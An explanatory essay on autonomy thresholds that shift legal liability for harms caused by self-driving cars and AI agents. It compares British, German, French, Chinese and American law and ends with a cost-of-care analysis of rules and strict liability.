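# Autonomy thresholds and liability for AI harms

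## What would an autonomy threshold decide?

An autonomy threshold is a defined degree of independent operation above which legal responsibility for harm caused by a machine moves from the person using it to another party, such as the manufacturer or an insurer. Driving law has the most developed examples, because some cars can now do part or all of their own driving, and legislators have had to decide when the person in the driving seat stops being the driver. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from a European think tank, proposes applying the idea to AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf. How well a threshold works depends largely on which legal responsibilities it moves, and a single road accident can show why this is difficult.

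A man climbs out of a broken-down van in slow motorway traffic and steps into the lane, where a car hits him. Consider two versions of this accident in which his injuries are identical. In one, the car was steering and keeping its distance, and the woman at the wheel had to supervise it by watching the road, but she looked away and did not brake. In the other, she had switched on a different feature of the same car, one that does all the driving in traffic jams, and she was reading her email on the dashboard screen, as the rules allowed.

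Such rules exist but vary by country. Carbuyer's *New rules for self-driving cars part of the Highway Code* reported that the British code lets drivers read emails on a built-in screen in some self-driving cars. A government bulletin, *A new section for self-driving vehicles has been added*, says that using a mobile phone remains illegal in these cars because research shows that phones distract drivers more than built-in screens do. Under the law firm Noerr's stricter reading of Germany's bill on automated driving, drivers could turn their attention from the traffic but could not read a newspaper, because it would leave them too distracted to take over.

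### Why the reading driver might owe nothing

A supervising driver is easy to hold liable for negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. Someone whose task was to watch the road, and who did not watch it, has plainly failed to take that care. The injured person normally has to prove the failure, but courts have made this easier in road cases. James Goudkamp, in *Automated Vehicle Liability and AI*, describes how judges across the common law world nominally ask drivers for reasonable care but have raised the standard until it comes close to liability regardless of fault. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), for example, the English Court of Appeal held a learner to the standard of a competent motorist, which a learner cannot meet. Drawing on the legal scholar Patrick Atiyah, Goudkamp explains this partly by judges' knowledge that an insurer will pay.

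The driver who was reading is harder to fault. Reasonable care depends on the task a person has, and nobody had given her the task of watching the road. The Scottish Law Commission and its counterpart for England and Wales, which advise on law reform, also argued on psychological grounds that the law should not blame people in her position for failing to notice problems. People find it harder to monitor a task passively than to do it, and they can do little about what happens on the road once their eyes and minds have left it. If that is right, the injured man on the motorway has no negligence claim against her and needs a different defendant.

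The carmaker is the obvious candidate for liability. Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defect in its product. *Mind the Gaps* (2025), a paper on representing traffic law in software, explains that a claimant has to show an injury, a defect, and that the defect caused the injury. That is much harder than showing that a driver looked away, because any defect is probably in sensors and code that the man has never seen. According to the paper, though, people may reasonably expect a machine that replaces a human to be as safe as the human would have been, and that benchmark would help him.

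Strict liability would remove the victim's need to prove carelessness, because the defendant is liable even if nobody was careless. It usually applies to abnormally dangerous activities. Germany also applies it to the registered keeper of a car, so a victim there can claim against the keeper whether a person or a machine was driving.

Vicarious liability makes one person liable for another's wrong, most often an employer for an employee's wrong at work. Suppose the woman was making deliveries for a courier firm. The firm pays for her lapse in the supervising version, but in the reading version there may be no lapse to make it liable. A threshold that removes the driver's liability can therefore remove her employer's too, unless the legislature provides otherwise.

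Comparative fault divides the loss according to each party's share of the blame. Since the man walked into a live traffic lane, a court might reduce his damages in both versions. Recourse is a claim by whoever paid the victim, often an insurer, against another responsible party.

### Four separate questions

The phrase "shifting to the developer" conflates at least four questions about liability: who faces prosecution, who compensates the victim, who ultimately bears the loss, and who answers to a regulator. Interface summarises the British framework as moving liability from the occupant to manufacturers or software developers once vehicles reach certain levels of autonomy. The statutes are more piecemeal, and liability may shift at a clear threshold for one question but at an unclear one, or not at all, for another.

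In British law, crossing the autonomy threshold changes criminal liability most sharply. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a "user-in-charge", meaning a person in a position to control a car that is driving itself but not controlling it, generally commits no offence arising from the way the car drives. Parliament left these sections to come into force at a later date. The immunity applies to criminal liability and does not determine who compensates an injured person for lost wages.

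In Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer directly liable when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself. This is a smaller change than it appears, because the insurer would also have paid, on the driver's behalf, if a person had been supervising the car. Goudkamp notes that the same policy has to cover both situations, which leaves less to dispute when it is unclear whether the person or the car was driving. In Germany, the liability rules are the same whether or not the car is driving itself. According to the law firm Ashurst, the country's automated driving law kept the existing scheme, under which the driver is liable if at fault and the registered keeper is liable regardless.

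An insurer that has paid the victim can seek to recover the money from anyone else who would have been liable to the victim, including the carmaker. But this claim falls under the ordinary law of negligence and product liability, so the insurer has to prove the defect that the victim did not have to prove. If it cannot, it bears the loss and presumably passes it on to motorists through their premiums. The developer of the driving system may therefore pay nothing, even though the car met the autonomy threshold.

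Regulators have their own reasons to act and can do so even when no one has been harmed. Since 28 May 2026, Texas has required a state authorisation for any company that commercially carries goods or passengers in vehicles without a human driver. The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* explains that officials can restrict, suspend or revoke the authorisation when a vehicle's operation has caused serious bodily injury or is likely to. A company could therefore lose its authorisation before anyone has sued it, or pay damages for one crash, fix the fault and keep operating. Private owners need no authorisation, so the requirement depends on commercial use and the absence of a human driver as well as on autonomy.

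### Rules, standards and the SAE levels

Under a bright-line rule, such as a speed limit, the legal outcome depends on one fact that lawmakers fix in advance, with little room for judgement. A standard, such as reasonable care, is a test that a court applies to the facts after the event. A threshold replaces a standard with a bright-line rule for at least one of the four questions. People who responded to the British law commissions' consultation wanted this kind of rule, a "clear bright line" between systems that require attention and systems that do not, so that drivers would be less likely to confuse them.

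The contrast between rules and standards is less clear in practice. Goudkamp describes negligence on the roads as a standard that has almost become a rule. The British immunity from prosecution, in turn, includes a standard. Once the human takes back control, their protection against the consequences of the car's earlier driving depends on whether they then drove as a "careful and competent driver" would.

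Most driving laws base their autonomy threshold, directly or loosely, on SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering document. SAE is an association of engineers in the vehicle industries. The document's scale has six levels, based on how the human and the system share the work of driving.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over on failure |
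|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no automation | Human | Human | Human |
| 1: driver assistance | Human and system; the system does one of the two | Human | Human |
| 2: partial automation | System | Human | Human |
| 3: conditional automation | System | System | Human |
| 4: high automation | System | System | System |
| 5: full automation | System | System | System |

Levels 4 and 5 look the same in the table because they differ only in where they work. A Level 4 feature works only within its operational design domain, the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its maker designed it for, while a Level 5 feature works wherever a typically skilled human could reasonably drive. Engineers call anything at Level 3 or above an automated driving system, or ADS. The international version of the document, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), is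 still the published edition, although it is due for revision.

A level applies to the feature in use, and one car may have several features. SAE International gives the example of a car with adaptive cruise control, lane centring and a Level 3 feature for motorway traffic jams, much like the car in the accident above. While the Level 3 feature is on, the woman reading her email is something between a driver and a passenger. She need not monitor the road, but she has to stay receptive, which SAE compares to being able to notice a telephone ringing without having been monitoring it. She must respond when the system asks her to take over or when a tyre bursts and the car lurches to one side, but she is not expected to notice that the glass has fallen out of a wing mirror. If she falls asleep, she is still the "fallback-ready user", because this scale assigns roles according to the feature's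 design, regardless of what the person is actually doing.

Legislators have based laws on SAE's levels, even though SAE describes them as "technical rather than legal" and the manufacturer assigns them. Legislators most often draw the line between Levels 2 and 3, where the job of watching the road passes from the human to the system. According to CMS's *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany*, German law requires constant supervision at Level 2 and lets the driver look away at Level 3, provided the driver can still retake control.

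There are many exceptions. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Highly automated vehicles* (2026), a July 2026 table of American state laws, shows about twenty states that drop the requirement for a licensed driver only at Levels 4 and 5, and a handful, including Iowa and Pennsylvania, that drop it for any vehicle with an automated driving system. The British government told Parliament in 2018 that its insurance scheme would not apply to Level 3 vehicles. Texas uses both thresholds in one statute. Under the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* (2025), an engaged system of Level 3 or above is legally the operator of the vehicle, but the provision that sends traffic citations to the owner or the authorised company covers only vehicles capable of Level 4 or 5. That provision therefore does not specify who receives the ticket when a Level 3 car speeds with its system engaged.

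The usual threshold also falls between Levels 2 and 3, where responsibility is hardest to assign. The Eno Center for Transportation (2017), an American transport think tank, thought responsibility was straightforward at Levels 1, 4 and 5. It compared Levels 2 and 3 to a "hot potato" because the human may have to take back control of the car at a moment's notice.

### Capability, approval and mode

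After choosing an autonomy level as the threshold, lawmakers must still decide whether legal consequences depend on what a system can do, what an authority has approved it to do, or what mode it was in when the harm occurred. These often coincide, and the hard cases arise when they differ.

The Texas rule on citations uses capability. It applies to a vehicle whose installed system is capable of Level 4 or 5, as long as the system is on. The British insurance scheme uses approval, covering a car as an "automated vehicle" only if the Secretary of State has put it on an official list. Goudkamp points out that a car that can clearly drive itself safely is therefore outside the scheme until the minister lists it, and that a listed car is covered even if the minister should never have listed it. The Florida Senate's *Autonomous vehicles; operation; compliance with traffic and motor vehicle laws;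 testing* (2024), a section of the state's traffic code, relies mainly on mode. It makes the automated driving system the operator "when engaged", whether or not anyone is in the car.

The two versions of the motorway accident differ only in mode. The car, its capabilities and its legal status are the same. Changing the facts a little separates the other triggers. Suppose the maker sells its traffic-jam feature as driver assistance, although it can drive perfectly well alone, and no authority has approved it for anything more. A woman who reads her email while using it would be protected by a threshold based on capability but not by one based on approval. She may have no way to tell whether the feature meets either threshold. According to American federal guidance quoted in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a very good Level 2 system and a Level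 3 system doing the same job may look alike to the average driver.

The opposite mismatch is also possible. Goudkamp imagines a listed car that drives itself safely on a dual carriageway but not in a congested city street. If it drives itself in the city and injures someone, the victim may still have a claim against the insurer, because the car was listed and was driving itself, even if not safely. That result is good for the victim, and it is an argument for not making compensation depend on capability.

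Mode looks like the most factual of the three, but applying it still takes judgement. Under the 2018 Act, a car is driving itself when it operates in a mode in which no individual is controlling it and none needs to monitor it. A data recorder cannot establish whether anyone needs to monitor the car. Goudkamp doubts that a car left in a dangerous parking position would count as driving itself, even if it had parked itself. He expects the greatest uncertainty in the seconds when control passes between car and human.

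An AI agent is software that plans and carries out a series of actions for a user without constant human supervision. If asked to arrange a trip, for example, it might compare flights, pick one, fill in the forms and pay. If it buys the wrong ticket, prosecution is unlikely, and the dispute will be over who refunds the money and who ultimately bears the cost. Anyone setting an autonomy threshold for agents would face the same choice of triggers: what the agent was able to do, what the company offering it had cleared it to do, or whether it was set, at the time of payment, to wait for the user's approval.

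## How do driving laws make the switch?

Britain combines two of these triggers, approval and mode. The person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for how the car drives only if a minister has authorised the feature that is driving it and that feature is switched on. The test does not use SAE levels. The design comes largely from the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which published three consultation papers between 2018 and 2020, received 404 written responses and recommended a new statute in January 2022. Parliament enacted much of their scheme in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*.

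### The case for a clear line

The commissions described the technology as a continuum with no dividing point of its own. They based their case for a legal line on the person in the driving seat. Humans "either pay attention or they do not", they wrote, so the law has to make clear when that person may stop paying attention.

They were also worried about over-reliance. A driver who mistakes assistance for self-driving will trust it too much, and the danger is greater if the system fails often enough to hurt someone but too rarely to keep her alert. There was also a commercial argument. If carmakers can tell customers that it's legal to do something else while the car drives, they have a reason to build cars that are safe with nobody watching, and with a clear line they know what they have to achieve.

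The Scottish Law Commission and its counterpart therefore proposed a demanding test, under which a feature would count as self-driving only if it could drive safely and legally even when nobody was monitoring the road, the vehicle or the way it drives. SAE expects the user of a Level 3 feature to deal with a burst tyre, but the commissions thought this unrealistic. Crashes involving tyre blowouts killed 612 people in the United States in 2019, and even attentive drivers tend to panic and brake hard, which makes things worse. A user who was reading email when the tyre burst would probably do no better.

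The commissions had the same objection to a French rule that users must respond to emergency vehicles, since a person who is deaf or playing loud music may not hear a siren. They suspected that such lists reflect what the driving system cannot do, when they should reflect what a distracted person can notice. A manufacturer could then blame the user for its own system's failings. But the commissions accepted that the system need not cope with a meteor strike, and that the user should deal with a small fire inside the car, because putting out a fire is not part of driving.

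The only thing a user may have to do is respond to a transition demand. The commissions accepted SAE's distinction between monitoring and being receptive, but attached three conditions. The demand must use sound, sight and touch, since about one person in six has a hearing impairment and may lawfully drive. It must give the user enough time to take in the surroundings. If nobody responds, the car must reduce the danger, at least by making a controlled stop in its lane with its hazard lights flashing.

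International rules for automated lane-keeping systems give the driver at least ten seconds to take over, but the commissions found no reliable evidence for any single figure. Some respondents doubted that taking over a moving car could ever be safe without a much longer warning. The commissions left each manufacturer to justify its own figure to the authorities. They also rejected a substantial minority's view that a self-driving car should always be able to leave the live lane before stopping. Some British motorways run traffic in every lane, so the rule would have required more of the car than of a human driver.

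Their test is stricter than SAE Level 3, because the user does not have to notice a burst tyre, but looser than Level 4, because the system's safety may still depend partly on her responding to the demand to take over.

### What the minister decides

Under section 1 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a car travels autonomously when its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it "with a view to immediate intervention". To pass the Act's test, it must be capable of travelling this way "to an acceptably safe standard" and with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. The Secretary of State has a good deal of discretion over what counts as acceptable, but must apply a published statement of safety principles. These must aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for safer roads overall.

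The line is clear for the woman in the driving seat because an official has already applied a safety standard to her type of car. The official weighs the evidence once for the whole type, so a court that later tries her case does not have to weigh that evidence again.

Each authorisation identifies the features that can drive the car. For each feature, it must specify how to switch it on and off, where and in what circumstances it passes the test, and whether it needs a user-in-charge. It must also name an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, which takes general responsibility for keeping the car up to the standard. The authorisation takes effect when it enters a public register, where anyone can look up which cars are authorised. If the minister later suspends or withdraws an authorisation, a user who could not reasonably have known about the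 change keeps her legal protection.

Some features will not need anyone in the driving seat. Everyone in the car will then be a passenger, and a licensed operator will oversee the journey. It will be an offence, carrying up to two years in prison, to use a car on the road with nobody in a position to control it unless it has both an authorised feature and a licensed operator.

### What the immunity covers

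Under section 46 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a person can be a user-in-charge only while an authorised user-in-charge feature is switched on. Her immunity under section 47 covers speeding, running a red light and dangerous driving.

She remains the legal driver for every other purpose. She still needs a licence and insurance, must be sober, and must make sure that any children are wearing seat belts. She keeps these duties even if she moves to the back seat while the feature is on. She must also check the car before she sets off. The Act makes it an offence to use an automated vehicle in an obviously dangerous state, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment if someone dies.

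British courts could already convict a driver of a serious driving offence for this kind of failure. In the 1980s case *R v Crossman*, a man drove off with a badly secured load, which fell from his trailer and killed a pedestrian. The commissions wanted a separate offence for users-in-charge to give the public a simple message that nobody can commit dangerous driving while an authorised car is driving itself.

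The immunity does not cover unpaid tolls, or a badly parked car that the user has chosen to leave. The user also loses it if she deliberately interferes with the car's equipment so that the feature works outside its authorised conditions, or knows that someone else has done so. The Scottish Law Commission and its counterpart gave the example of a user warming a temperature sensor with a hairdryer so that a system designed not to start in freezing weather would start anyway.

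A user keeps her immunity even if she makes an honest mistake about when to use the feature. French law is stricter, protecting drivers only if they switched on the system in accordance with its terms of use. The commissions considered and rejected this approach because manufacturers might write ever longer terms to protect themselves, and a user might have to decide at the roadside whether the rain was moderate or heavy. The commissions argued that if heavy rain makes the system unsafe, the manufacturer should make it impossible to switch on in heavy rain.

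The offences from which the user is immune do not pass to anyone else. If the car speeds, the regulator raises it with the authorised entity, and can issue a compliance notice, impose a financial penalty or suspend the authorisation. *Automated Vehicles* (2022), the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's summary of their report, gives the example of stopping in a box junction. A human driver might be fined £130, but the company would not be fined automatically, and the regulator would first try to find out why the car had stopped there. Companies can still commit other crimes, such as withholding safety information.

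### A takeover, second by second

The hardest cases for a sharp rule arise when control passes from the car to the person. Suppose the Act is fully in force and the woman is reading her email on the motorway. At 60 seconds the car issues a transition demand, with a chime, a message on the screen and a vibrating seat. The Act sets no fixed length for the transition period, but if this car allows ten seconds, the period ends at 70 seconds.

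At 65 seconds she is still finding her glasses when the car drives into a lane that a red cross has closed. She has committed no offence, because under section 48 her immunity ends only when the car has issued a demand and the period has run out. Until then the car should have carried on driving safely and legally, so the breach is a matter for the regulator and the company. A single traffic infraction is a ground for suspending the authorisation.

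Now suppose she takes the wheel at 67 seconds, with the car still in the closed lane. She is now the driver and appears to be committing the offence that the car began. Section 47 still protects her if the offence results from something the car did while she was the user-in-charge, and does not also result from her driving worse than one could reasonably expect of a careful and competent driver in the circumstances. She should be protected if she moves over at the first gap in the traffic, but probably not if she speeds up to take advantage of the empty lane.

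The commissions had first proposed a harsher test, which gave a defence only to drivers who could not have avoided the offence. The Bar Council, which represents barristers in England and Wales, objected that performance varies among competent drivers, and even for the same driver over time. Another respondent pointed out that someone who looks up and sees a collision coming will grab the wheel before understanding the scene. The commissions relaxed the test in response.

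Now suppose that at 72 seconds she has ignored the demand and is still reading. Her immunity ended at 70 seconds, although she has not touched the controls. If the car stops in a live lane, she could be prosecuted for stopping unnecessarily on a motorway, and possibly for careless or even dangerous driving. If it parks safely and legally at the side of the road, she has committed no offence, because ignoring a transition demand is not a crime in itself. Her risk of prosecution therefore depends partly on how well her car can bring itself to a safe stop. The commissions expected this problem to become less serious as cars improved.

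Even at this stage, the Act preserves her immunity if the offence results from the car's failure to deal safely with an unresponsive user, as its authorisation requires. She would be immune, for example, if the car swerved across two lanes when it should have stopped. Section 49 also prevents a court from treating her as the cause of something the car did if she did not in fact cause it. That is hard to reconcile with the commissions' recommendation that she should be responsible for anything the vehicle does once the period has ended. Prosecutors may have to base their case on what she failed to do.

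The drafting is less clear when she takes over just before the deadline. Suppose she takes the wheel at 68 seconds and is still trying to leave the closed lane at 72. Read literally, section 48 removes her protection at 70 seconds, because the car has issued a demand and the period has ended. Exposing a driver to prosecution when she has responded in time and driven carefully would be perverse, so a court may look for a narrower reading.

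These cases can depend on a few seconds, and section 51 requires a defendant who claims the immunity to prove that she was the user-in-charge at the relevant time and that the transition period had not run out. If she argues instead that the car failed to deal safely with her lack of response, she only has to produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. Section 51 does not mention the careful-driver test, so the prosecution presumably has to prove that she drove badly after taking over.

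She will need the car's records. The international rules on lane-keeping systems require a recorder that logs the date and time of each activation, deactivation and transition demand. They do not require it to log the car's location. The Scottish Law Commission and the Law Commission of England and Wales recommended adding this, and 67 of the 85 people and organisations that answered the question supported it.

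A user who has had a heart attack cannot respond to a demand before the deadline, and English law has no simple defence for her. Courts have treated a diabetic who lost control after taking insulin without eating as sane but acting involuntarily, and one who lost control after missing his insulin as legally insane. The commissions thought the law in England and Wales needed reform for all drivers, and left that to a separate project. They thought general reform was unlikely in Scotland, so they recommended a specific defence there for people who cannot take over because of illness.

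### Who pays the injured person

This timing should not affect whether the man hit on the motorway is compensated, because the same insurer will normally pay whether the car or the human was driving. If the car was driving itself, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 also lets him claim without proving carelessness or a defect. The Act covers accidents that the car only partly caused, such as when the car creates a danger and the human then handles it badly.

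The woman herself may gain the most. Compulsory motor insurance in Britain protects the people a driver injures, but it need not cover the driver's own injuries. Under the 2018 Act an insured person can claim too, so if her car drives itself into a barrier while she is reading, its insurer has to compensate her.

The insurer owes her nothing if the accident was wholly due to her negligence in letting the car start driving itself when it was not appropriate. The policy may also exclude her claim if she made software changes it prohibits, or failed to install an update that she knew, or ought to have known, was critical to safety. Even in these cases, the insurer must pay a stranger whom the car injures, but it may then be able to recover the money from the person who neglected the update.

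Suppose the injured man's losses come to £400,000 and a court would hold him a quarter to blame for stepping into the traffic. The insurer pays him £300,000 and can then try to recover the money from the carmaker. It may recover the full amount if it proves that a defect in the driving system caused the crash, but it recovers nothing from the carmaker if it can't prove this because the engineers disagree or the data are incomplete. The man keeps his money either way. The scheme spares him a long dispute about software by leaving it to the insurer, which can afford experts.

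### What applies now

The insurance rules came first and have been in force since April 2021, but they apply only to cars on the official list. The immunity from prosecution depends on several further steps. The minister cannot authorise any vehicle under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* until the statement of safety principles takes effect, which requires the approval of both Houses of Parliament. The statement was still a draft in September 2026. The transport-technology association ITS UK supported it as a strong and sensible foundation in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026).

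The government announced in 2025 that it aimed to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027. Nobody in Britain can be a user-in-charge until the minister authorises a car and the immunity comes into force. Until then, section 47 does not protect a person who reads at the wheel, however well the car drives.

### Germany keeps the human as driver

German law also lets people look away from the road but still treats them as drivers. Under section 1a of the Road Traffic Act, someone who switches on a highly or fully automated function and uses it to control the car is still its driver, even though she is not steering by hand. Section 1b lets her turn her attention from the traffic and the controls, provided she remains *wahrnehmungsbereit*, or ready to perceive.

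The user must take over without delay when the system prompts her, or when she realises, or "obvious circumstances" ought to make her realise, that the conditions for using the system no longer apply. The Scottish Law Commission and its counterpart found it unclear what would count as obvious. When the Bundesrat, the upper house of the German parliament, considered the rule in 2017, the examples given included important road signs and bad weather. The commissions doubted that a user who was not concentrating would notice a road sign, or notice that the car was disobeying it.

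The legal outcome of the same takeover would therefore be less certain in Germany. At 65 seconds the woman already has a duty to take over without delay. The system must give her a sufficient time buffer, but she has no fixed period of immunity, so a court would have to decide whether she had reacted quickly enough. She might even have been at fault before the demand if thick snow had been falling for several minutes and she had not looked up.

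The distinction matters much less to the injured man, because section 7 of the Road Traffic Act makes the keeper strictly liable in either mode, except in cases of force majeure (an extraordinary outside event). The driver is also liable under section 18 unless she can show that she was not at fault, which she has a good chance of doing if she was using the function as the law allows. Compulsory insurance covers both claims.

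In Germany, the keeper's strict liability for deaths and injuries in one accident is normally capped at €5 million in total, but the cap rises to €10 million if the use of an automated driving function caused the damage. This autonomy threshold raises the limit on compensation but leaves the same person liable.

A separate 2021 law covers cars that can operate without a driver in defined areas. It requires a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch off the system or approve a manoeuvre remotely, and it requires the keeper to insure that person as well.

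### France and China turn to the manufacturer

French law transfers the fine, which the British commissions chose not to do. While an automated system is controlling the car in accordance with its terms of use, the manufacturer or its agent, not the driver, is criminally responsible for offences resulting from the car's manoeuvres. The driver must still be ready to retake control for a police officer or an emergency vehicle.

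China is considering a similar switch. On 25 August 2026 the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress gave a first reading to a revised Road Traffic Safety Law that adds a chapter on autonomous vehicles. The manufacturer or importer would be responsible for handling any traffic violation that occurs while the autonomous function is active, Xinhua reported in *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles in draft road safety law revisions* (2026). The legislature published the draft three days later for 30 days of comment, according to 紫牛新闻's *道交法修订草案征求意见已公布，其中对自动驾驶汽车有多项规定* (2026). Chinese bills usually go through three readings, so the wording may still change.

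The draft distinguishes autonomous vehicles from driver assistance. An autonomous vehicle continuously performs the entire task of driving in place of the driver, within the conditions its maker designed it for. Driver assistance performs only part of that task. The ordinary rules apply to cars that have only driver assistance and to autonomous vehicles whose self-driving function is switched off. Law professor Zheng Zhifeng told China Youth Daily that it is no longer appropriate to hold the driver responsible when the system is driving (刘, 2026, *为自动驾驶划定安全红线*).

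Manufacturers would have duties before any violation occurs. The Beijing News reporter 吴 (2026) explained in *道路交通安全法拟修订，自动驾驶汽车道路交通安全制度将写入法律* that an autonomous vehicle must pass a test of its compliance with traffic rules before it can be registered for the road. Its manufacturer must also ensure that nobody can activate the autonomous function outside its design conditions, a duty the British commissions also wanted for carmakers. A Chinese manufacturer that believes a violation had nothing to do with the autonomous function would have to prove it, whereas in Britain the person in the seat has to prove that she was the user-in-charge. Incomplete vehicle records would therefore count against the manufacturer in China and the driver in Britain.

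Few Chinese motorists would benefit at first. An industry figure quoted in *自动驾驶首次被写入法律，车企承担激活状态下违法责任* (武, 2026), an article in the business outlet Yicai, put the share of new-energy passenger cars with Level 2 assistance at 65 per cent. Drivers of these cars would remain responsible for any violation. The authorities approved the first two Level 3 models only in December 2025, for trials in designated parts of Beijing and Chongqing.

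A rule that depends on whether the function is active gives manufacturers an incentive to have the system switch itself off a second before a collision, because the driver may then appear to have been in control. 武 reported that the Chinese industry already sees this as a problem for regulators to resolve. In Sixth Tone's *China Moves to Address Self-Driving Cars in National Law* (2026), Zheng Fei, a legal scholar who advised the government on the provisions, warned that carmakers can deactivate their systems and might tamper with them after an accident to avoid liability. He called for clearer rules on how long carmakers must keep data and how to prevent tampering.

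Zheng Fei also said that the draft leaves liability during handover unresolved. At 65 seconds in the example above, the function is still active and the Chinese manufacturer would be responsible for the closed lane. At 72 seconds, liability might depend on whether the system had switched itself off when its warning expired, which the manufacturer decides when it designs the car. The British rule avoids some of this difficulty by ending the immunity after a period that the regulator has reviewed.

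The draft would give China a clear rule for speeding tickets, but it does little for a seriously injured pedestrian. It would extend compulsory traffic insurance to autonomous vehicles and leave the details to the State Council, China's cabinet. It also encourages manufacturers, importers and owners to buy commercial insurance. But according to Zheng Fei, it does not fully address civil compensation, product liability or criminal liability.

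### American states redefine the driver

American legislatures have often made the switch by changing who counts as a vehicle's "operator". Florida and Texas, for example, give that role to the driving system. This helps the person in the seat, who is no longer the operator when the car speeds. But software cannot pay a fine, so the law also has to identify a person or company that can.

Georgia's traffic code instead defines an operator to include a person who causes a fully autonomous vehicle to move with its driving system engaged. This keeps the legal role with the user even when the car drives itself, so someone at home who sends an empty car to collect the shopping could be its operator.

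These definitions mainly concern traffic law. They do not by themselves determine who compensates an injured pedestrian, who may still have to prove that someone was negligent or that the car had a defect. A Michigan law passed in 2016 deals with compensation more directly. It allows manufacturers to run on-demand fleets of automated cars, but requires them to assume liability for each incident in which the system is at fault while it controls the car, subject to the state's insurance rules. This clearly transfers liability to the developer, but it still depends on a finding of fault, and fault is hard to apply to software.

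## What does a sharp switch gain, and what does it cost?

A sharper switch than Michigan's would make the manufacturer pay whenever its system was driving, so nobody would have to prove fault. The British law commissions wanted a clear line mainly so that people would know when they could stop watching the road. Economists have added arguments about the cost of disputes and the prevention of accidents, but their models also show some drawbacks.

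### The cost of writing and applying a rule

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared what rules and standards cost to create and to use. A rule usually costs more to create, because lawmakers have to work out in advance what people should do. A standard costs more to use, because people have to predict how a court will apply it, and the court then has to work out the answer. Which is cheaper overall therefore depends on the number of disputes. If a rule costs £50 million more to write than a standard but saves £1,000 in each dispute, it recovers the extra cost after 50,000 disputes.

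Road accidents reach such numbers. Vehicle collisions injure roughly 5.2 million people a year in the United States, according to *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024), a report on American liability law and insurance. Many of them happen in similar ways. The harm AI agents might do is more varied, from buying the wrong ticket to deleting a company's records, and some kinds may occur too rarely to justify the effort of writing a rule for them. Kaplow's reasoning therefore supports a sharp line more strongly for driving than for agents, at least until courts have seen enough disputes to know which ones recur.

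Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to act as the law intends if they can easily find out what it requires before anything goes wrong. The woman reading her email on the motorway could check whether her car is on the British register. To learn what a court would consider reasonable for someone in her position, she would need a lawyer, who might be wrong.

Certainty is also worth money to insurers and their customers. If nobody knows whether the user or the developer will be liable, both may pay to insure against the same loss. An injured person may also sue both, as Weil and colleagues expect with semi-autonomous cars, because it may be hard to establish who was responsible and some drivers could not pay. Each defendant then needs its own lawyers and experts, and a clear line would let one of them leave the case early.

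A sharp switch makes it clear who is liable but does not reduce the liability. Marchant and Bazzi (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, describe manufacturers' worries about liability as one of the greatest obstacles to faster deployment of autonomous vehicles, and conclude that the worries are justified. If manufacturers had to pay for every accident above the threshold, they could budget more accurately, but they might pay more. Some might delay selling cars that would have been safer than human drivers.

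### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

The argument about prevention starts from a test for negligence that Judge Learned Hand set out in the American case *United States v. Carroll Towing*. Under this test, a person is negligent if they skip a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm it would prevent. That expected harm is the size of the harm multiplied by the reduction in its probability. *A Simple Model of Efficient Tort* (1998) credits Hand with the first explicit use of cost-benefit analysis to assign this kind of liability.

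Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, proposed an easier task for the courts. A court applying Hand's test has to compare the cost of a precaution with the cost of accidents. Under their alternative, it only has to decide which party was in the best position to make that comparison and act on it, and make that party bear the loss. This party, which economists call the "cheapest cost avoider", then has a reason to pay for a precaution when it costs less than the accidents it would prevent, and to pay for the accidents otherwise.

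An autonomy threshold applies this idea to a whole category of products. The legislature assumes that above a certain level of autonomy the developer is usually the cheapest cost avoider, so courts do not have to decide this in each case. The assumption is plausible for many failures, because a developer can correct the software in every car, while a user can only watch one. But autonomy is a rough guide to who can prevent harm. For example, the user of a highly autonomous agent may be able to prevent the worst harm very easily by not giving it her bank password.

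Shavell (2020), in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, explains why courts may struggle to judge a developer's care. They would have to decide, for example, whether a car's sensors should detect black ice, or how thoroughly a company should test a modified material. He expects courts to set some standards too high and others too low, and to overlook some precautions. A company that is strictly liable has a financial reason to consider every precaution, including those a court would overlook.

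### A worked example

To see how these arguments interact, suppose an automated system sometimes causes an accident that costs a bystander £100,000. The user can take care by monitoring the system, and the developer by testing it more thoroughly. Each precaution costs £2,000 a year.

| Who takes care | Yearly chance of harm | Expected harm | Cost of care | Total yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
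| Neither | 10% | £10,000 | £0 | £10,000 |
| User only | 5% | £5,000 | £2,000 | £7,000 |
| Developer only | 4% | £4,000 | £2,000 | £6,000 |
| Both | 1% | £1,000 | £4,000 | £5,000 |

The cheapest outcome is for both the developer and the user to take care. Testing reduces the expected harm by another £4,000 if the user is already checking the system, and checking reduces it by another £3,000 if the developer is already testing. Each precaution costs £2,000, so both pass Hand's test.

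Below the autonomy threshold, the user pays for all the harm. Checking the system saves her £5,000 a year in expected damages, so she does it. The developer pays nothing and has no reason to spend £2,000 on testing unless its customers demand it. The total cost is £7,000.

Above the autonomy threshold, the developer pays for all the harm. Testing the system saves the developer £6,000 a year in expected damages, so it does the testing. The user has no financial reason to check the system. The total is £6,000. If the law has to place the whole loss on one of them, it should choose the developer.

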